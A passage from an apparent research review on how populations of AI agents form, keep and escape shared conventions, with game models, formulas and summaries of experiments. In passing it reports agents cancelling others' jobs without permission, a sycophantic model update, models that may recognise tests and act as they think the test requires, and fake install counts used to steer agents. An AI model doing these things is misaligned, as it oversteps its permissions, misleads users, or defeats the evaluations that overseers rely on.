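Agents can also do badly together when there is no dilemma or convention. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served all users, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could communicate. The users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table shows results for two Claude models, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

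| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

Greed doesn't explain most of this. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without permission, but the group usually scored higher when they did. In the group bookings, agents often confirmed an order before reading a message about what someone wanted.

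Simple changes to procedure prevented many failures. In the clinic, all agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment for urgent patients, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, higher than for the coordinators. For group orders, 73% of failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded when rerun with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% when rerun without the block.

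The users' competing interests were the same as before, so those interests alone can't have kept the results poor. The experiments also don't show lock-in, because agents couldn't copy strategies from one episode to the next.

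## Where AI agents depart from the model's population

The copying model assumes a very large population whose members reconsider independently, meet at random and follow the same rule. They see accurate shares and payoffs, and choose from a fixed list of strategies in a game that never changes. AI agents can break every one of these assumptions, and the effect on lock-in differs from case to case.

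| Assumption | How it fails | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Very many agents that revise independently | Copies of one model share preferences and can make the same errors at the same time | Shared preferences can leave only one stable state; shared errors shorten the stay in any state |
| Each agent decides for itself | A provider can change all its agents at once | Less likely for habits the provider controls |
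| Random mixing | Agents deal mostly with a few partners | Either way |
| One copying rule | Models and operators differ | Either way |
| Accurate shares and payoffs | Popularity counts are hidden, outdated or fake | Less likely if hidden, more if outdated; fake counts can start or end it |
| Fixed strategies | Agents write new tools and converters | Usually less likely |
| Constant payoffs | Popular options become crowded | Less likely, unless copying is conformist |

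### Shared preferences and shared errors

Agents that run on the same AI model may share a preference. Suppose every agent picks A nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Any two agents then match 82% of the time, but knowing one agent's pick doesn't help predict the other's. Their deviations average out, so the share of 10,000 agents picking A is as steady as the population model assumes. The shared preference acts like the built-in bias h in the response curve, tilting the population towards A. If it is strong enough, it removes the state in which most agents use B. The population then can't get locked into B, but it will end up on A even if A is worse.

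Agents may also make the same errors at the same time. If they all read the same misleading web page, for example, they may all become more likely to pick B that week. These deviations don't cancel out. Suppose each agent's choice has variance σ² (the usual measure of fluctuation) and any two choices have correlation r. The average of N choices then has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, while the average of M independent choices has variance σ²/M. The two are equal when

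M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

With 10,000 agents and r = 0.05, the effective number of independent agents, M, is 10,000/500.95, or about 20. At the same correlation, M is about 17 for a hundred agents and still only about 20 for a million, because it cannot exceed 1/r.

In the format game's poor state at s = 3, 7% of agents use A and the tipping point is 17 percentage points away. If 10,000 independent agents all reconsidered at once, the share of A would typically move by about a quarter of a point. If their choices were correlated with r = 0.05, it would typically move by nearly 6 points, and a few increases of that size in a row could take the population past the tipping point.

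The wait before a population leaves a convention by chance grows exponentially with the number of independent agents, so correlated errors can make a practically permanent state temporary. M alone does not determine the wait, because it describes ordinary fluctuations and leaving a convention takes a rare, large one. For example, 10,000 agents with k = 3 and h = 0.1 could be in the state they disfavour, where 0.5% pick A. If their choices have a correlation of 0.05 because 20 firms each run 500 agents that always choose together, the earlier formula gives a wait of several hundred thousand rounds. The same correlation could arise because a shared glitch makes all 10,000 agents choose alike in one round out of 20, and the population would then jump to A after about 4,000 rounds on average.

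Published correlations for language models are often much higher than 0.05, but most of them don't belong in this formula:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, used as judges, were worth about two independent ones.
- In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by a single model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.
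- Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let 30 copies of a model see one another's answers and then revise their own. By a measure of how varied the answers were, they were worth 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents.

These papers compare answers across many questions, so a common preference also counts as correlation. If every model gets question 5 wrong and question 6 right, their errors are highly correlated. But agents choosing a file format face the same question repeatedly, so a common preference is a constant bias and doesn't add to the fluctuations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects for numerical estimates. Different models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. But on any given question,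 a team of 30 did almost exactly as well as independent draws would have.

Agents that respond in the same way make the same errors at the same time when they all receive the same changing information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models traded an asset. With neutral commentary, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. When every model read commentary saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. A shared message could similarly push a whole population of agents past a tipping point.

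Using models from different developers may help only a little. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing model families was the only change they tested that lowered the correlation, but the nine judges were already a mixed group. Ross and colleagues compared seven models and found that more capable pairs were more correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs, they could easily have missed an effect of provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlations between more capable models, as well as between models from the same developer.

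### Agreement without copying

AI agents can largely agree because they share a preference, even without imitating one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which 50 agents each chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The agents saw prices, capacities and customer ratings, but not one another's choices. On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 agents, depending on the run. For a given set of carriers, agents running on GPT, Claude and Gemini all had the same favourite.

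Someone who saw only the first day's choices might suspect herding, but the agents hadn't yet made any choices that others could copy. They agreed because they judged the same list in the same way. (The list did show how many rated shipments each carrier had, so carriers with a long record may have had an advantage.)

The market then undid much of this agreement. The three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day, but their share settled at about 42%, compared with 18% under random choice. Popular carriers ran out of capacity and turned customers away, and their prices rose. When the researchers made prices respond more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more slowly but ended up with a similar share.

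Some runs stayed much more concentrated than others, with the top three carriers' final share ranging from 31% to 69%. Differences between the simulated markets, such as which carriers were in them, accounted for 76% of the variation, so the wide range is not in itself evidence of lock-in. The researchers didn't run the same market repeatedly with different chance events, so the study can't show whether history determined which carrier won.

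Ezaki and colleagues also tried showing agents each carrier's recent popularity, which had no clear effect on concentration. Splitting the agents among the three vendors lowered the top three carriers' share from 46% to 41%, which could have been chance. Showing remaining capacity lowered it to 29%. With only five runs for each change, the study could have missed modest effects. But mixing vendors might not help much when their models favour the same carrier. All the agents also used the same prompt template, and separately designed agents would probably agree less, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the initial agreement as an upper bound.

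### Central updates

Independent agents leave a bad convention only if enough of them switch, but a provider can switch all its agents at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic (too eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update took two days to reach everyone. OpenAI reduced the sycophancy that Sunday night by editing the system prompt, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sycophancy isn't a convention, but a provider could impose or remove one, such as a file format, in the same way.

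A new model can also change what agents choose without anyone intending it. In tests by Amplifying, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Drizzle, a tool for connecting JavaScript programs to databases, 21% of the time and its rival Prisma 79%. Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle. Users may not choose to change models themselves. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) records that OpenAI's coding agent Codex used o4-mini by default up to release 0.19.0 and GPT-5 after that.

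When providers choose for their agents, the relevant population may be a few firms. Suppose three providers run 50%, 30% and 20% of the agents in the format game, and everyone uses B. If the largest switches its agents to A, agents using A get 2.5 and agents using B get 2.0, so the other providers gain by following. If only the provider with 30% switches, its agents get 1.9 while the rest get 2.4, so it has a reason to switch back. Whether the bad convention lasts then depends mainly on the firms' interests and whether they can agree, and the number of agents hardly matters.

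Providers don't have complete control, even over their own models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and similar creatures too often. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors involving creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, and OpenAI says that reusing a model's output as training data can reinforce such a habit. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the habit reappeared in that model, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

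An agent's behaviour also depends on prompts, tools, memories and third-party components that the provider doesn't control. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents from two providers on six choices between equivalent ways of writing code. All four had the same defaults, but when the existing code consistently used the opposite approach, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. So if a provider changed a default, its agents might still follow the old convention in projects whose code already uses it. The convention could also survive in instructions and tools that agents and their operators copy from one another.

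Central control therefore makes lock-in less likely for habits that come from the model, if the provider notices them and wants to change them. It has much less effect on conventions stored outside the model.

### Different partners and different copying rules

Unlike agents in the model, deployed agents don't meet at random. An agent may exchange work mainly with others in the same firm. In the network experiments, having few partners made some conventions easier to overturn and others harder, so assuming random meetings could lead the model to either overstate or understate how hard a convention is to overturn.

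Agents may also copy by different rules. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) compares two in which an agent looks at a random peer's strategy. Under one, which leads to the replicator equation, the chance of copying rises steadily with the strategy's payoff. Under the other, called "imitate the best", the agent copies the strategy only if that strategy currently has the highest payoff of all.

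Golman constructed a game with five strategies, three of which (2, 3 and 4) are stable once everyone uses them. When the payoffs are extreme enough, the population reaches a different one under each arrangement, from nearly any starting point:

| How agents copy | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|
| Always imitate the best | 2 |
| Always the replicator rule | 3 |
| Sometimes one rule, sometimes the other | 4 |

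Strategy 5 does very badly and strategy 1 does very well against it, so agents move to strategy 1 at first. Strategy 1's advantage disappears as strategy 5 dies out, and the outcome then depends on how many agents still use strategies 3 and 4. Under imitate the best, agents abandon these two as fast as they abandon strategy 5. This lets strategy 2 spread, since it pays well only when hardly anyone uses 3 or 4. Under the replicator rule, strategies 3 and 4 do well compared with strategy 5, so they spread too. Strategy 3 then wins because it gains more from its own spread. When agents mix the rules, enough of them keep using strategies 3 and 4 to stop strategy 2 from spreading, but strategy 4 keeps its early lead over strategy 3.

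The result holds however rarely agents use one of the rules, so knowing how agents usually copy may not be enough to predict where the population ends up. But Golman's proof relies on making the payoffs more and more extreme for a given mixture of rules, so it doesn't show how much a rare rule matters in an ordinary game. Mixing these rules would make no difference in the format game, because both have their tipping point at 40% A.

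Agents can also differ in what they gain from a strategy. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) studies agents that copy the highest earner, even if that agent's payoffs differ from their own. The population always settles if every agent gains by matching others, but it may never settle if some gain by differing from the majority. In an example with 100 agents, the same starting point led either to a resting state or to endless fluctuation between 37 and 63 users of one strategy, depending only on the order in which the agents reconsidered.

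### Popularity counts can mislead

If agents can't see how common a strategy is, they can't give its popularity extra weight. They may still encounter common strategies more often, or learn which one is popular from the partners they meet. If they can't see payoffs, the payoff exponent is effectively zero, and a higher payoff doesn't help a strategy spread.

Outdated counts can make lock-in more likely. A total of past installs never falls, so a tool looks popular long after people stop choosing it. If B has 100,000 more installs than A, and 1,000 users a week now install A and none install B, A needs 100 weeks to catch up. Until then, agents that rely on the total would still see B as the more popular tool.

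Someone could also inflate a count on purpose. In the response curve, fake users of A have the same effect as agents that always choose A. Suppose k = 2, h = 0.1 and only 3.5% of agents use A, the option they are biased towards. Adding about 11 fake users of A for every 100 real agents removes the stable state with mostly B, and the population moves to A. Moving it from A to B, against its bias, takes about 29 fake users of B per 100 real agents. In both cases, the population keeps its new convention after the fake users disappear.

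These figures assume that agents respond to the displayed share as they did in the opinion experiments. An agent that prefers any tool with at least 1,000 installs would respond differently. A few fake installs could easily mislead it about a tool just below the cut-off, but adding them to a tool well above it might not affect the agent's choice.

### Agents that reason about the convention

Agents in the copying model respond to what others are doing now, but a language model can also reason about what others are likely to do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and a group of people open questions, such as to name a letter or a city. Sometimes any valid answer earned the reward, and sometimes the answer had to match, or differ from, another participant's. The models were paired with copies of themselves:

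| Reward for | Copies of a model that agreed | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 72% | 31% |
| Differing | 27% | 4% |

Copies also agreed more often than people did when neither matching nor differing was rewarded, which reflects a common preference. Their agreement rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was rewarded, so they were adjusting to what they expected the other participant to do. In their written reasoning, the models discussed which answers others would find obvious.

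This could help agents escape a bad convention together. Suppose everyone uses B in the format game, and an agent believes that a fraction c of the others will reason exactly as it does and make the same choice, while the rest will stay with B. If it stays, it earns 3. If it switches, it expects 1 + 3c, which exceeds 3 when c is above two thirds. Agents that are confident that most of the others run on the same model as they do might therefore all switch at once. But an agent that expects the others to stay has reason to stay too, so reasoning can also preserve the convention.

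In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models that the other players were copies of themselves and had them play once, without communicating. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of seven types of game. Several smaller models did well when they had to match but badly when they had to differ. In games with four to six agents and three options each, most of the smaller models did worse than a standard benchmark for players who can't coordinate. The researchers didn't test the frontier models in these larger games. None of the games began with an established convention, so it is still unclear whether agents would reason their way out of one.

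### New strategies and converters

Copying can't revive a strategy that nobody uses, but agents can invent new ones, and a new AI model may work differently from its predecessor. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its code edits through short Python scripts and used about half as many tool operations as GPT-5.4. A population might therefore abandon both A and B for a strategy that wasn't available when the convention formed.

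An agent could also write a converter between the two formats. Suppose this raises the payoff of a mismatch from 1 to 2. At s = 3, the poor state with 7% A disappears, and the population settles at about 83% A from any starting point where both formats are in use. Under the replicator equation, both conventions remain stable, but the tipping point falls from 40% to 33% A. A converter therefore makes lock-in less likely or easier to break, and reduces the harm from any lock-in that remains.

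### When being common lowers the payoff

In the format game, a strategy's payoff rises as it spreads, but it falls when agents compete for something scarce, as in the freight market. When payoffs fall this way, the two-strategy theorem allows only one stable mixture if the popularity exponent is below 1. Strongly conformist copying could still lock a population in, because it can drive out a rare option even when that option has a far higher payoff.

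In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied the minority game, in which players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win a point while the others lose one. Eleven agents played repeatedly and saw which side had won the last three rounds. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

| Pro agents | Share of the population | Pro agents' advantage, points per round |
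|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | +0.11 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.02 |
| 3 | 27% | −0.04 |
| 6 | 55% | −0.33 |

The paper explains this with a simple model. Flash-Lite agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and Pro agents choose the other side with probability q. When there are few Pro agents, the side they choose is usually the smaller one. The two groups balance when the share of Pro agents is

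2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

The researchers estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737, which gives a predicted share of 14%. The measured advantage disappeared at about 13%, but with so little data the prediction could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%.

Pro agents could have kept an advantage at higher shares by spreading across both sides, but they tended to move together. In groups of two, three and six, their choices correlated at 0.22 to 0.25. When all 11 agents ran on Pro, the correlation was 0.16, so they fluctuated like about four independent agents (11/(1 + 10 × 0.16)). These correlations are across rounds of the same game, as the formula for effective population size requires.

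Giving each agent a private random number lowered the correlation in groups of two and six but not in the group of three. It didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number.

The experiment was small, with one pair of models and one to three runs per setting. The loss in the group of six doesn't show that a more capable model is a disadvantage, since any six of 11 agents form a majority if they choose alike.

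If operators copied whichever model earned more in this game, the share of Pro agents should settle near the point where Pro's advantage disappears. But operators might choose a model because it is popular, or because it is better at other work. They could then all end up with Pro, even though the all-Pro population did worse in this game, losing 0.40 points per agent per round compared with 0.26 for the all-Flash-Lite population.

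## Testing for several stable states in a controlled population

A researcher who controls a population of agents can choose where it starts, change what the agents see and run it again. That makes it possible to test directly whether the population has more than one stable state. Near-universal use of A has at least four explanations other than a convention:

| Other explanation | How to recognise it |
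|---|---|
| A is simply better | The population moves to A from every start, even with nearly everyone on B |
| The agents share a preference for A | They keep picking A when nearly everyone else uses B |
| Something in the environment favours A, such as an instruction or the order of a list | Their choices change when it changes, but not when the other agents' choices do |
| The population is still changing slowly | Populations with different starts keep getting closer together |

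### Repeated runs from the same start

The simplest test is to run a population many times from the same starting state, varying only chance events such as who meets whom. If some runs settle on convention A and others on convention B, a better option or a shared preference can't be the whole explanation, since neither differed between runs.

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) reports such a split in groups of 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents that repeatedly chose among 16 positions. Position 0 paid a bonus, the rest paid a reward that peaked at position 12, and agents earned a little more for sharing a position with their neighbours. Qian tested nine combinations of payoffs, running each eight times. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, the whole group ended up at position 0 in every run, but when the two were comparable, the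 outcome differed between runs. Each run had only 18 rounds, so the experiment doesn't show how long either outcome would have lasted.

If every run ends the same way, the population may still have another stable state. One example is the format game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, at s = 3, when agents respond fully to payoffs (b = 1) and reconsider once per round on average. A large population that starts at 50% A passes 95% A after about nine rounds. The poor state, with 7% A, is also stable, but a population must fall below the tipping point of 24% A to reach it. In a population of 500, chance would carry fewer than one run in a million from 50% down to that point. No practical number of runs from 50% A would reveal the poor state, just as 1,000 runs from an empty start could miss the second stable word in the naming game.

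### Runs from different starts

If the same population starts at 10% A, it falls to 7% and stays there. One run from this start is enough to find this stable state, which a million runs from 50% would probably never reach. Starts at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would all lead to the good state, so it is important to include starts close to consensus on each option.

Each starting population should include at least a few users of each option, since agents can't copy an option that nobody uses. If agents learn from past encounters instead of a displayed count, the researcher can fill their memories with successful games on one option.

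Runs that end at different shares of A may still be moving toward the same stable state. At s = 2.7 the format game has only one stable state, at 97% or 98% A, but a population that starts at 10% A takes a long time to get there. After 20 rounds it has reached only about 16% and is gaining less than 0.3 percentage points per round. With 500 agents, random variation from round to round would hide such a slow rise. The population doesn't pass 50% until about round 50, so an experiment that ended at round 20 could easily report a second stable state by mistake.

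A good check on a suspected stable state is to start one population below it and another above it. At s = 3, a population that starts at 2% A rises towards 7%, and one that starts at 15% falls towards it. At s = 2.7, both would rise. The check also rules out cases like the urn with coloured balls, where the share does not tend to return to any particular value.

Running the population from different starting conditions shows that history matters, but not what keeps the population in the state it reaches. The test can also miss a stable state that none of the starting conditions leads to, which is more likely when there are many options or when agents interact with only a few partners.

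### Raising and lowering an outside influence

A researcher can also test for hysteresis by increasing some outside influence in small steps, letting the population settle at each step, and then reversing the steps. If the population has two stable states over part of the range, its share of A in that part will depend on whether the influence is rising or falling.

In the format game at s = 3, the influence could be a flat bonus per meeting. As the bonus rises from zero, the poor state shifts from 7% to about 15% A, then disappears when the bonus reaches about 0.15. The population then moves to the good state and stays there when the bonus returns to zero.

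The influence has to be one that the agents respond to. Agents that follow the logit rule ignore a flat bonus, so a researcher who used one might wrongly conclude that there was only one stable state. Adding agents that always choose A avoids this problem as long as the others respond to what they see or meet.

A gap between the upward and downward paths can also come from lag, as it might have in the opinion experiments. The researcher can check by repeating the sweep with longer waits. A gap caused by lag shrinks towards zero. If there are two stable states, the gap should settle at a nonzero width, although with extremely long waits chance would eventually close it too.

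The size of the gap can also be hard to interpret. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, pressure on Mistral agents to adopt a claim rose and then fell. The area between the upward and downward paths was 0.248 for an implausible claim, 0.159 for a borderline one and zero for a plausible one. The last area was zero because the agents adopted the plausible claim so readily that the upward path was already at its maximum. Agents that ignored the pressure completely would also have produced an area of zero.

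### Measuring the response curve

The remaining test uses individual agents instead of an interacting population. The researcher shows them made-up populations with different shares of A and plots how often they pick A against the share shown. On the plot's diagonal, the chance of picking A equals the share shown, so the share would stay the same. The population has a stable state wherever the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below as the share increases, and a tipping point wherever it crosses from below to above.

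For the format game at s = 3, the curve looks like this:

| Displayed share of A | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 15% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 19.6% |
| 30% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 55.6% |
| 90% | 93.0% |
| 99% | 98.8% |

The curve crosses the line three times, but for shares between 7% and 24% it is never more than about 0.6 percentage points below the line. We would need more than 16,000 choices at a 15% share alone to be reasonably sure that the curve is below the line there, with a gap of two standard errors. A conformist curve is much easier to measure. With k = 2 and h = 0.1, agents shown 20% support for A pick it 12% of the time, and about 65 choices would be enough by the same standard.

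Counting how often a fitted curve crosses the line can hide this uncertainty. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) used the fact that a curve less steep than the line everywhere can cross it only once. The line has a slope of 1, and the paper put an upper limit of 0.904 on the slope of its fitted curve, which implies a single state. But resampling the data gave a 95% interval for that limit of 0.783 to 1.021, which extends above 1. The steepest part of the curve always depended on the situation with the fewest observations, 185 decisions. Over the range of shares that mattered for the fitted population, the slope without attackers was at most about 0.61, which is more reassuring. The paper notes that the result rules out two stable states in the fitted model, not in the language models themselves.

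The simple curve also assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the displayed share. If agents remember earlier encounters, the researcher needs to measure how they respond to each possible memory instead, as Flint and colleagues did for the naming game.

### Hiding popularity

None of these tests shows by itself that popularity keeps a population in its present state. To test this, the researcher can hide the shares from a population already in the poor state and change nothing else.

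In the format game, hiding the shares reduces the popularity exponent to 0. With b = 1, the sensitivity falls from 3 to 1, and the population moves from 7% A to 62% A, the only remaining resting state. When the shares become visible again, the population is well above the tipping point and climbs to 98% A. This result would show that displayed popularity had kept the agents on B, and would rule out a shared preference for B as a sufficient explanation. It wouldn't show that A is better, because hiding popularity could also move a population away from a good convention.

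If the population stays on B, the agents may still be keeping each other there, because an agent that can't see any counts still loses by using A when its partners use B. The researcher can test for this by pairing each agent with scripted partners that use A and B equally often. In these meetings A earns 2.5 on average and B earns 2, so agents that used B only because of their partners should switch to A once they notice.

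Hiding popularity from the start gives a baseline for how much populations differ by chance. For each model, Hashemi and colleagues took the world without recommendation counts and made 1,000 random splits of its agents into two halves. The halves differed very little, so the much larger differences between worlds with visible counts were not just sampling noise.

### Choices that can change the answer

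Spreading runs over many starts is usually better than repeating one start. If eight runs from one start all end on A, the chance of ending on B could still be as high as 31%, the upper 95% confidence limit. With 25 runs the limit is 11%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. These limits apply only to the start that was tested.

Researchers can miss a stable state if they test groups that are too small. In the format game's poor state, a group of 50 has only three or four users of A. Chance could soon eliminate them or push A past the tipping point, and in either case the researcher would not see the stable mixture at 7%. The researcher should therefore test a group about as large as the one they want to make predictions about, or test several sizes.

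The length of a run can affect the measured tipping point. Shymanski and colleagues simulated committed minorities for 200, 1,000 or 5,000 steps, and the minority needed to convert the population was smaller in longer runs. When they measured the time to full adoption, they treated runs that ended before full adoption as unfinished, which sensibly avoids confusing slow change with no change.

Testing each model separately may not be enough if the deployed population will be mixed. Suppose half the agents have a conformity strength of 3 and the other half 0.5, and neither half has a built-in bias. The second group would never lock in by itself. But without bias, a mixed population has two stable states if its average strength is above 1, and here the average is 1.75. If only a tenth of the agents had a strength of 3, the average would be 0.75 and there would be only one stable state. Mixing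 models won't necessarily cancel their biases, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models leaned in similar directions across the opinion pairs tested.

Payoffs should come from the agents' task where possible, because a prompt that promises points for matching may affect agents differently from a failed handover they have to repair. The researcher also needs to check that agents respond to the payoffs at all, because a population that ignores them looks locked in. Before the main experiment, Qian offered one group only the bonus and another only the graded reward, and confirmed that each group moved to the behavior its payoff favored. This check cost $8.76 of the project's $138.76 total.

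Agents can also converge on a position because they share a preference for its label. To prevent this, Qian gave each agent its own random labels for the positions.

An agent that recognises the experiment, as models can with the naming game, may behave as it thinks the experiment requires. One could check for this by comparing response curves from an abstract game and an ordinary job with the same payoffs. If the curves differ, the game is a poor guide to the job. Written reasoning can also show what an agent considered. Hashemi and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every reasoning log they recorded. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

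### Predicting which groups will change

A model of lock-in is more convincing if it predicts which populations will leave a convention and which will not. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested such predictions with people in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2020; journal version 2021). They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members, and assigned six groups to each of nine conditions.

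In every period, each participant met a random partner and chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Participants' preferences then switched to green at random times, until everyone would have been better off with green. But a participant whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which grew with the number of people in the group who chose that colour, so the first people to switch paid the most.

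The researchers calculated the tipping point from the payoffs:

tipping point = ½ × (1 − benefit/penalty)

Here the benefit is what a person gains from choosing the preferred colour, and the penalty is the largest possible one. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the tipping point is 30%. Some people should switch before the tipping point because they expect their example to speed up the change. With plausible assumptions about these expectations, the model predicted that groups would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35% and keep it if it was higher.

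| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

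According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, an article by the same researchers, no more than 20% of participants abandoned blue at any time in the baseline groups. (The article counts ten successes out of twelve for the poll and public information together, one more than the 2020 paper.)

The model was right about 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions. Half of these groups changed, so always predicting no change would have been right for only 12. The researchers estimated participants' expectations using data from these same experiments, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. But when they estimated the expectations from only half of the conditions, the model still predicted the others well. The fixed tipping points of 23%, 30% and 43% were not very close to 35%, so the results support a cut-off somewhere around 35% more than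 that exact figure.

In the other five conditions, the tipping point calculated from payoffs wasn't enough to predict whether a group would change. It was 43% in all five, yet 16 of the 30 groups changed. The poll and the public information gave people a reason to expect that others would switch too. Agents that reason about one another could be just as sensitive to such information, so a prediction tested under one prompt might fail under another.

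A similar experiment with AI agents could measure response curves for some models and prompts, then use them to predict what happens with others. Researchers would publish the predicted stable states and tipping points before running the populations, as Qian did. They would include cases close to the predicted boundary, where a wrong predictive model is most likely to fail, and compare the predictive model's score with that of a simple guess such as "the population stays where it starts". De Marzo and colleagues' test of 20 opinion pairs per model is close to this, but their agents gained nothing by matching.

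## Detecting lock-in among agents in use

An operator or regulator who suspects lock-in has to begin with records of what the agents have already done, because nobody can restart a live population with 10% of its agents using convention A and observe how it changes. Judging from those records, a population can look locked in when it isn't.

### What the records need to show

To work out how strongly agents copy, an investigator needs five pieces of information about each choice:

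| Information | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|
| Which strategy the agent used | Its operator |
| When it switched | Its operator |
| How popular each strategy looked at that moment | The registry or platform that displayed the counts |
| What each strategy earned | The operator, and sometimes the agent's partners |
| Which model and instructions the agent ran on | The model's provider and the operator |

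Usually no single organisation will have all five. Even in finance, where firms must keep detailed records, the research on agents has large gaps. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on trading agents that run on language models and lists five elements needed to reconstruct a decision, including the inputs with their times, the model version and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three of these elements.

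OpenTelemetry, a logging standard, has conventions for recording an agent's steps and tool calls. But Ren and colleagues note that these don't cover when an input was current, so an investigator might not know which install count an agent saw. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs, kept for at least six months, for systems it classes as high-risk, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include algorithmic trading. Even where the rule applies, the logs from when a convention formed may be gone before anyone investigates.

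The investigator also needs a persistent identifier for each agent that shows who controls it, so that copies following the same instruction are counted as one choice.

One group of agents in real use left an unusually complete record. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small German wikis, and used them to exchange questions and answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed the edits of 1,201 usernames. An agent could look only at the page it was editing and a list of the latest edits, so the researchers could reconstruct what it might have seen, but not what it actually read. The agents made up their own usernames and typically used each one for about two hours, and nobody recorded a payoff.

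### Estimating the exponents

Suppose that newcomers choose between A and B in proportion to attractiveness, p^a × v^b. Taking logarithms gives an equation that an investigator can fit to the records by linear regression:

ln(nA/nB) = c + a ln(pA/pB) + b ln(vA/vB)

Here nA and nB are the numbers of newcomers that adopted each strategy in some period, and the shares and payoffs are those they saw beforehand. The constant c captures any built-in bias. Three weeks of made-up data show how it works:

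| Week | Shares of A and B | Payoffs of A and B | Newcomers adopting A, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 3, 3 | 500 |
| 2 | 80%, 20% | 3, 3 | 716 |
| 3 | 50%, 50% | 4, 2 | 667 |

Week 1 shows no bias, so c = 0. Week 2 gives a = ln(716/284)/ln 4, or about 0.67. Week 3 gives b = ln(667/333)/ln 2, or about 1. The sensitivity s is therefore about 3.

The standard error of a is about 0.07 if the newcomers choose independently, but about 0.5 if choices made in the same week have a correlation of 0.05. A standard error of 0.5 is too large to tell whether copying is conformist.

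Only B users can switch to A, so an investigator estimating a from data on switches should divide the number of switches to A by the number of B users, and the number of switches to B by the number of A users. Using the raw counts lowers the estimate of a by exactly 1, so agents that copy random peers would seem unaffected by popularity.

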